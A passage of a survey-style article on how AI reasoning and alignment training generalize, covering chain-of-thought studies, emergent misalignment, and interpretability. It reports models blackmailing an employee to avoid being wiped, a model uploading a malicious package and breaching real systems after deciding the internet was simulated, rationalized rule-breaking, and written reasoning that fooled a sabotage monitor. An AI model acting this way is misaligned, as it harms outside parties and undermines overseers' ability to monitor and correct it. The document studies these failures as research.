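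The losses in the formula are for the steps as they occur in the new task. If these steps differ from the ones in training, the bound gains an extra term for each step's shift. Writing out the steps therefore helps when the new task combines familiar steps in a new way.

Liang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to apply operations such as "reverse" and "rotate" to strings of symbols, then gave it longer sequences of operations than it had trained on.

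| Training tasks | Writes out steps | 3-step tests | 5-step tests | 7-step tests | 9-step tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The written steps helped enormously, but accuracy still fell more on longer tasks than independent mistakes would explain. A model that gets 99.3% of three-step tasks right should get about 98% of nine-step tasks right if every step is equally hard. The model actually got 79.3%, so the steps must have been harder in longer tasks. One possible reason is that the model copied out the remaining operations at each step, and at the start of a nine-step task that list was longer than any in its training.

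The copying still helped. In a related test, accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the researchers left the remaining operations and the current string out of the written steps.

### A breakdown with two operations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) got a far worse result on a similar problem. They trained networks from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation advances every letter 13 places in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task required two operations in a row, and the networks learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

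Zhao and colleagues' networks got every chain exactly right when tested on combinations from training, but got 0.01% right when trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth.

The networks wrote the intermediate string correctly, then finished as if the task were a similar one from training. Asked to advance APPLE twice, for example, such a network might write NCCYR and then CCYRN, moving the first letter to the end when it should have advanced all the letters back to APPLE. By contrast, networks that had only learned to advance and then move got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong when asked to move and then advance. The order of the operations doesn't affect the final string, so the networks could apply them in the familiar order and still reach the right answer.

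Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" beyond them. Networks trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Fine-tuning on around 0.015% of the new cases quickly repaired failures on new combinations. The researchers also prove an upper bound on error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it can't show that a model must fail.

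Liang and colleagues probably got different results largely because their model had broad pretraining and learned from far more combinations. Five operations in chains of three allow up to 125 sequences, so learning each operation separately is easier than memorizing the sequences. When there are only three pairs to learn, a network gains much less by separating the operations.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that such results are weak evidence about frontier models. Reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course when one fails, but shifting letters only requires following a fixed procedure. A network with about 600,000 parameters may also be too small to reason at all. Zhao and colleagues never compared their networks with people, who also reason badly outside their own field.

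The objection about size is weaker now that a revised version of the paper includes networks of up to three billion parameters, trained from scratch, and two fine-tuned language models with 8 and 14 billion. These showed similar trends. But fine-tuning on a few letter puzzles may teach even a capable model a narrow habit, so it reveals little about how the model would approach a new problem without that training. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) argues for using small models, which made more than 1,700 training runs possible, but acknowledges that they are orders of magnitude too small to reason in natural language.

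Evidence from larger models doesn't fit a general breakdown. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest counterexample. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested a milder shift by altering the prompts given to Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. The model's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6% when it wrote out its reasoning and from 92.0% to 89.2% when it didn't, so the drop was only 0.4 percentage points smaller with reasoning.

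A narrower version of Zhao and colleagues' argument still holds and is useful. A fluent chain of correct-looking steps doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the steps as separate, reusable skills, and a test with only familiar combinations won't show whether it has.

### One model's reasoning in another model

If a chain of thought captures something about the problem itself, it should also work for a model that didn't write it. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this by replacing one model's reasoning with another's. They used five models and 100 medical problems that asked for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. A separate model first deleted any stated answers from the reasoning so the others couldn't copy them.

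Agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66% when they were given the same reasoning, but they also agreed more often on wrong answers. Reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24% to 44%. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 43% to 24% when it was given reasoning from the weakest of the five models.

Pal and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek model further, rewarding right answers. Afterward, its reasoning led other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. The 15 computer science and healthcare researchers they surveyed tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement, although the survey covered only four ways of generating it.

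A written explanation can therefore lead other models to the same answer even if the explanation is wrong. When several models check one another on an unfamiliar problem, their agreement is weak evidence for the answer if they have all read the same reasoning.

### Reasons for rare situations on the road

Driving is a natural place to try written reasoning, because dangerous situations are often rare. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*, published in November 2025, describes driving systems trained to imitate recorded drivers as brittle in such situations, where examples are few and the systems have little understanding of causes. A recording shows that a driver slowed down, but not that they did so because a ball rolled out from between two parked cars.

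NVIDIA researchers built a collection of driving scenes with written reasons that link what is on the road to the driver's decision. Software drafted many of the reasons, and people were also involved. The model learns to write such reasons and to plan the car's path. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, a later stage of training rewarded the model for giving reasons that matched the reference ones, acting consistently with its own reasoning, and driving smoothly without collisions.

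The researchers compared it with a version trained on the same data without the reasoning. In 75 simulated scenarios, the version with reasoning came too close to other vehicles 11% of the time, compared with 17% for the version without it. This is the right comparison for judging whether the explanations helped, and the improvement is substantial if it holds up. But if each version drove each scenario once, they had about 8 and 13 close encounters, a difference that chance could easily produce. A simulation also contains only the rare situations that its designers thought of.

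NVIDIA has since released a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes it as better at reasoning and at predicting paths in rare situations. It has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as earlier versions, and uses views from all around the car. Better driving therefore wouldn't by itself show that the written reasons caused the improvement.

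Rewarding a driving model for actions that fit its stated reasons could also make those reasons less informative, as Dembinsky and colleagues found with attribution maps. The model could learn to write a reason that suits its planned path without choosing the path for that reason.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Zhao and colleagues' networks sometimes reached right answers through wrong steps, and larger language models can also write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint such as "I think the answer is (A)" to a question. The hint often changes the model's answer but is often missing from the written reasoning. In another, researchers corrupt or delete some of the written steps, and the final answer often stays the same. Someone who used that reasoning to predict the model's behavior on a new question would be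 basing the prediction on the wrong cause.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to give more faithful explanations. The explanations were much simpler than a chain of thought. A model classified a short text, for example as positive or negative, and then named the word that mattered most. They counted the explanation as faithful if hiding that word changed the model's answer.

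To make training data, the researchers hid each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They then trained the model to name that word. The share of faithful explanations for positive and negative posts rose from 12% to 30% with the smaller of two models, and from 14% to 25.5% with the larger.

Many answers don't depend on any single word, which limits how high these figures can be. The words that the researchers had found by trial changed the answer only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Since there were only two possible answers, no other single word could have done better. Training therefore closed most of the gap that it could have closed.

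Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. After training on posts, the larger model's score for naming words rose by 7 points on sentence pairs and by 4 on news topics. Training on one style of explanation also helped with others, such as rewriting a text so that the answer would change. But the gains from training models to rewrite texts or black out words didn't reliably extend to new tasks. Doi and colleagues note that similar training data would be hard to build for a chain of thought, because every step should influence the later ones as well as the answer.

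Measuring faithfulness is difficult too. Dhaini and colleagues applied two published measures to the same explanations and got conflicting results for roughly half of them.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It found, among other things, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

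Written steps are most informative when the model couldn't have found the answer without them. In Liang and colleagues' nine-step tasks, accuracy was 79% with written steps and 5% without, so the model must have relied heavily on the steps. As models solve more problems without writing steps, there are fewer problems where we can be sure of this. A model can then write a reason that is true, relevant and even useful to the reader but had no part in producing its answer.

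## Teaching language models the reasons for rules, 2022 to 2026

People can give a language model the reasons for the rules it should follow, as well as explanations of single answers. Developers need those rules to work in situations they didn't foresee. They can train a model to refuse a thousand requests for scam emails, but they can't list everything that might go wrong once it reads a company's mail, runs programs and spends money. To behave well in those situations, the model has to generalize from the cases it was trained on.

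*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post about getting AI systems to act as people intend, compares generalizing to unfamiliar situations with recognizing forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines may cope with four. Six tines are harder, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is harder still. The author, who used to work on such networks, thinks a chatbot that ends up running the world would be about as far from its training as the wooden fork. He or she proposes training on more varied and more serious decisions, such as what to do when a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. But the author worries that a model that reasons well might later reject a conclusion it was trained to state, if the rest of its training conflicted with it.

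### From example answers to written reasons

The simplest way to teach a model how to behave is to have people write good answers, or pick the better of two, and train the model on those answers or choices. This leaves out the reasons for their choices. A model trained on a refusal to explain how to poison someone could learn to avoid helping with harm, or just to avoid the word "poison".

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which put some of the standards in writing. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to short principles, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and these judgments replaced human ratings of harmfulness. One principle, for example, favored the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). The principles were instructions and did not include the reasons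 behind them.

In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to use the rules in its own reasoning. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the method was based on the observation that strong reasoning models answer more safely when the prompt contains the safety policies. But a prompt with all the policies is very long. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method, OpenAI gave a reasoning model the specifications for each category of risk, collected the reasoning it wrote, and trained on that. The model can then apply a policy that isn't in its prompt.

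*STAR-1* (2025) introduced a small dataset of this kind, with 1,000 examples. Its policies cover eight categories of risk, and each policy states an objective and the rules for responding. For example, a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details falls under privacy and personal data. The objective gives a brief reason for the rules, but the model mostly practices finding the policy that applies. This helps more with new requests in a known category than with situations no policy covers.

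In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains why they should act in certain ways. A spokesperson told Fortune that models have to "generalize and apply broad principles" to use good judgment in novel situations. For example, the constitution generally puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other values for now, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to be able to correct. A model that can use this reason could apply it to a kind of oversight that no rule mentions, such as a monitoring program it finds during a task. Anthropic kept firm rules for some especially dangerous cases, where a model that reasons its way to an exception could do great harm. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude might not always live up to it.

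### Harmful training that spreads

Training can also carry over in ways nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security holes, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

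Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that the spread follows a pattern. They fine-tuned models on harmful data in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a harmful answer was possible. For each question, they measured its distance from the training data inside the original model, before any harmful training:

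$$d = 1-\cos(a,c)$$

Here $a$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes at the end of the question, and $c$ is the average of such lists over the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score fell with every increase in distance. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby questions alone didn't explain the pattern.

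The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances before calculating it, and they used the layer that gave the strongest result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, the nearest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no such link.

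The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues took a harmless-looking dataset in which the assistant professes odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and turned the replies into short programs that return the same sentences. They did the same with the bad medical advice, and turned the insecure code into advice. The content had about half as much effect in code form as in advice form, presumably because the test questions were ordinary requests in words, like those in the advice data.

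Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal state before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and could account for 20% to 50% of the variation. They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the damage may therefore come from new training overwriting earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

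If good conduct generalizes just as unevenly, a model that learned it in conversations may not show it when it works alone with a company's email.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic found this problem in its Claude 4 models. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that Kyle, an employee, is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

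Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause of such behavior and tested remedies. They attributed it to a gap in the safety training, after also considering that training might have rewarded it by accident or that it had spread from training in other skills. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI characters in its pretraining data would.

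The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on the name. Misconduct also fell during further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, whereas it should have risen if the rewards had caused it.

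The researchers first tried to reduce misconduct by training on dilemmas much like those in the tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't do so. This training only lowered the average rate of misconduct across the tests from 22% to 15%.

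The researchers then changed how they produced the answers by instructing the model that wrote them to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting answers included ethical reasoning more often, and training on the best set cut misconduct to about 3%.

The two kinds of answer can look similar. In a transcript produced without the instructions, a model that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". In a transcript produced with the instructions, a model faces replacement because of an unfair comparison. It decides not to falsify the data, notes that the comparison is unfair, and plans to finish its assigned work and object through proper channels.

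### Advice for people with dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less informative, so Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset that looked quite different from the test. The dataset consists of conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice.

In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether to relax a rule requiring human approval for automatic defenses that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers have begun to exploit the delay. The rule dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude works from the reason for the rule. It declines to name a new threshold and first asks why the 2019 response went wrong, since a higher limit would make a repeat more damaging if nobody has fixed the cause. It then suggests a change that serves the rule's purpose, which is to let software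 take minor, easily reversed steps immediately and keep human approval for the rest.

The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Added training data | Amount | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
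| The same, larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice achieved as much as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

To generate this dataset, Claude divided the constitution into sections, wrote a scenario for each, and improved the scenarios. It then answered them under instructions to follow the constitution, reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit better. Skipping the step that improved the scenarios raised misconduct to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, hardly better than no added training.

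Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a much wider range of misbehavior and does not resemble any of this training. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in that category. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 does. The two released models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence. Both comparisons suggest that a good score is not very informative once developers have trained on something close to the test, as Dembinsky and colleagues found with attribution maps.

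### Documents and stories about Claude

Developers can also train models on documents about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing it, then trained models on them as they would on web text. Some of the documents were neutral or critical, as real ones would be. The models then went through a short round of ordinary chat training.

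Training on over 300 million tokens of such documents, including some stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, with more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AI, cut it from 65% to 19%. These rates are for blackmail alone and for models that had received little other safety training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% and 3% in the earlier experiments.

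None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI character's thoughts, so a reader could learn the reasons for its choices. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work just as well. If so, the stories may help by changing what the model expects of AI characters, and the narrated reasons may add little.

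One worry was that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled its contents better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. That is encouraging, but the models had also trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved all three. Even after this training, a model gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

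Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefits lasted through later training. They applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to several versions of a smaller model, some of which had already been trained on the documents. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage to the end.

### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that in such training data the reasons matter more than the actions. Their best evidence comes from the two test-like datasets, because the AI makes the right choice in every transcript of both. The result was similar when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data doesn't explain it either.

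However, the datasets differ in more than their reasons. The instructions that produced the better answers also told the model to be open, respect rules and defer to people. The model in the unfair comparison both explains its refusal better and acts better, by taking its objection to the people in charge. Training on such answers could teach that conduct directly.

The final rewrite of the advice raises the same difficulty, because it could have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons. The answers before the rewrite were already written under instructions to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained some reasons, yet training on them barely helped. In the appendix, training on good answers reduced misconduct even more when an instruction to pursue goals ruthlessly came before them. Reasons can't easily explain this result, because adding the instruction changes the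 situation in which the model behaves well but not its reasons.

Variety also helps by itself. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety chats, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the three tests improved faster during training. The additions showed the model that the same standards apply when tools are available, but they didn't explain any rules. The advice may have had a similar benefit, since Claude generated it from many different principles and types of situation.

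A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. The models in these experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have read about it. But training on thousands of similar dilemmas could teach a model to recognize the type, which would explain why such training improved results on the tests but not on the audit. This is less likely to explain the results of training on advice, where the model never faces a dilemma of its own. A model could still work out from the contrived details alone that a scenario isn't real.

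A cleaner experiment would hold the recommendations fixed and change only the reasons. One model could train on the full advice, another on the same advice without its reasons, and a third on the advice with reasons from other conversations, much as Dhaini and colleagues swapped explanations between examples in a prompt. Until someone runs this experiment, the results are good evidence that carefully reasoned advice generalizes better than bare examples of good conduct, but weaker evidence that the reasons are responsible. A study cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* adds to the doubt. It found that training on simple reasoning could make models about as safe as training on more elaborate reasoning.

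### Disagreement about how far the training carries

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment in a research plan, not an experimental result, but Lindsey's team investigates the company's own incidents and so sees many of the cases in which training failed.

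Other recent evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

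The two views mostly concern different cases. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, so someone had foreseen them. Lindsey's complaint is about how models behave in situations that training didn't cover, and Anthropic had a serious example of that in the summer of 2026.

### A simulation that was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

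In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 spent hours getting an account on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes, so that it could upload a malicious package for its target to install. Fifteen outside machines, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter the company's database.

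Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. At one point it wrote that the site's bot defenses seemed like the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on outsiders. It then decided that the site was probably simulated and continued.

So the model could state the right rule and the reason for it when it mattered, but it misjudged the facts that determine whether the rule applies. To find out whether it could have judged them correctly, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies took 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them.

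Anthropic also restarted the run from earlier points with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45% of runs, as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there. Even with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

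The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within its assigned systems came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the longer a model continues a course of action, the more likely it is to keep going. Models are trained on the constitution and the advice data long before they start a task, so a principle learned in training may have to influence a model that has already spent hours acting against it.

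The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had a similar name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was an exact copy. It stopped when it found out otherwise, but in most reruns from that point it continued.

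Anthropic found no single cause, but notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may lead a model to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain. If so, "this isn't real" was a shortcut that was almost always correct in training. In a small fraction of training runs, Mythos 5 had already excused reckless acts this way, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox.

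Other training transcripts show that a model can use the reason for a rule to justify breaking it. In one, the instructions warned against running a program because that could compromise security. The model noted the warning but ran the program, reasoning that it was only an image optimizer. Anthropic found this pattern in about 0.1% of the runs that it flagged for biased reasoning. The excuse that the tests wouldn't check was far more common, at 42%.

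Training did reduce the problem. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had compared two versions and chosen the one trained without some early exercises in respecting boundaries. In one such exercise, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model gets a reward only for accepting that. Anthropic now considers omitting the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from the middle of the model's training and trained it further with a broader set of these exercises. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1. These exercises reward a way of acting and needn't explain it, so teaching reasons is evidently not the only kind of training that carries over to new situations.

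Newer models also did better when Anthropic recreated the incident in a simulation. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the situation was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell how they would act on the real internet.

These incidents make *Teaching Claude Why* less reassuring. By May 2026 Anthropic had used the paper's methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet the audits before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misconduct this severe. No audit had included an exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Kutasov and colleagues had said they couldn't rule out harmful behavior in scenarios their tests didn't cover.

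The written reasoning also misled a safeguard. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to an AI monitor that checks transcripts for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it included only the actions and their results.

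## Predicting behavior on new inputs from a model's internals, 2022 to 2026

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, so some researchers study the computation inside the network instead. They want a mechanistic explanation good enough to predict what the model will do on untested inputs. A more modest goal is to detect when a model gives an answer for an unusual reason, even if the answer looks normal.

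Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a claim about a model's internals should make predictions that could turn out wrong. Their example is a system that translates into Spanish, where the word for "the" in "the doctor" depends on the doctor's gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and a single unit in the network makes the translation masculine. That unit might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a statement that the person is male, which would not. Both explanations fit every training sentence, just as several rules a network could learn may fit the same data. Only sentences unlike the training data can show which explanation is right.

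### Networks that check brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a network's internals on familiar inputs can be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

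| Example | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(()` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Test on new strings only |

The networks differed in their number of layers, some other settings and their random seeds. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their answers varied widely on 1,000 new strings of the third kind. Of the networks, 66 accepted all of these new strings, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires.

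Another 18 networks, all single-layer, accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule is right on only about 75% of the familiar strings, so these networks must have used something else in training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the components that determine how much each symbol contributes to the processing of another. At the end of the string, where the network makes its decision, they measured how much weight each head gave to each bracket. In `())(`, the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones only at the third position. The researchers counted a head as tracking nesting if its weights separated positions like this from the rest in at least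 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. The absence of such a head was a less reliable predictor, since about a third of the networks that rejected most new strings had none.

A harder test is to predict the behavior of networks that weren't used to fit the predictor. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing networks that follow nesting from those that don't, where 0.5 is again chance.

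| Basis of the prediction | Other networks had the same settings | No other network had the same settings |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Past tests of networks with the same settings predicted the rule better than the networks' internals did. Internals became useful when the settings were new and past tests predicted no better than chance. This is encouraging because developers rarely have a close precedent for a new model.

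The method also worked on 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences fit both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front". For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Networks with an attention head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to use the second, correct rule on new ones (AUC 0.76).

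### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Researchers often test an account of a network's internals by ablation, which means disabling a part and checking what changes. Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks spread its attention evenly, erasing any pattern. If the heads that tracked nesting helped carry out the nesting rule, the networks should have followed the rule less often afterward.

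That happened in networks with heads that always gave more weight to the misplaced positions. But most of the heads that tracked nesting favored those positions only if the whole string had more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise favored the other positions. Networks with these heads rejected more of the new strings after ablation, so the pattern had made the networks less likely to follow the rule that it predicted.

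This reversal appeared only when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as a real prediction requires, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. A quarter of the heads of the more common type changed what they favored on the new strings, which may explain the difference. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still counteract it, but it is weaker evidence that the patterns used for prediction did so. For the English questions, disabling the predictive heads had almost no effect either way.

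The effects of ablation on familiar strings also only weakly predicted its effects on new ones, with a correlation of 0.24. This is probably partly because ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, which left little variation to correlate. A part of a model that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may therefore still matter a great deal on new ones.

Jing Huang and colleagues reached a more favorable view of causal tests in *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors* (2025). They used a language model's internal features to predict whether its answers would be correct. On unfamiliar inputs, features that helped cause the model's answers on familiar inputs predicted correctness better than other features did.

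These results are compatible because the two groups predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same data, so they could identify the rule a network had learned from a side effect of learning it, even if that side effect didn't cause the network's behavior. Huang and colleagues predicted errors on individual inputs, where it helps to check whether the computation that normally produces the answer is working. A company with one large model is closer to Huang's situation, since it can't train 270 versions to learn which patterns go with which behavior.

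### Flagging unusual reasons

In 2022 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit unrelated to the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. The method finds an explanation for a model's behavior on trusted inputs, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for its output on a new one. If it doesn't, the system flags the output for review. This doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

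Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera shows the diamond in place. Normally the picture looks right because the diamond is there. If the system let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera, the picture would still look right, but for a different reason. A person who sees only the picture can't tell the two cases apart, but a detector with access to the system's computation might.

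In practice, researchers have used simpler statistics in place of the explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt named one character, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it named another, such as Bob. In one version of the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The researchers trained anomaly detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's when the names were new.

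The table gives the average AUC across detectors and the best detector's AUC for each of two models. A dash means the model never properly learned Bob's rule, so there was nothing to detect.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
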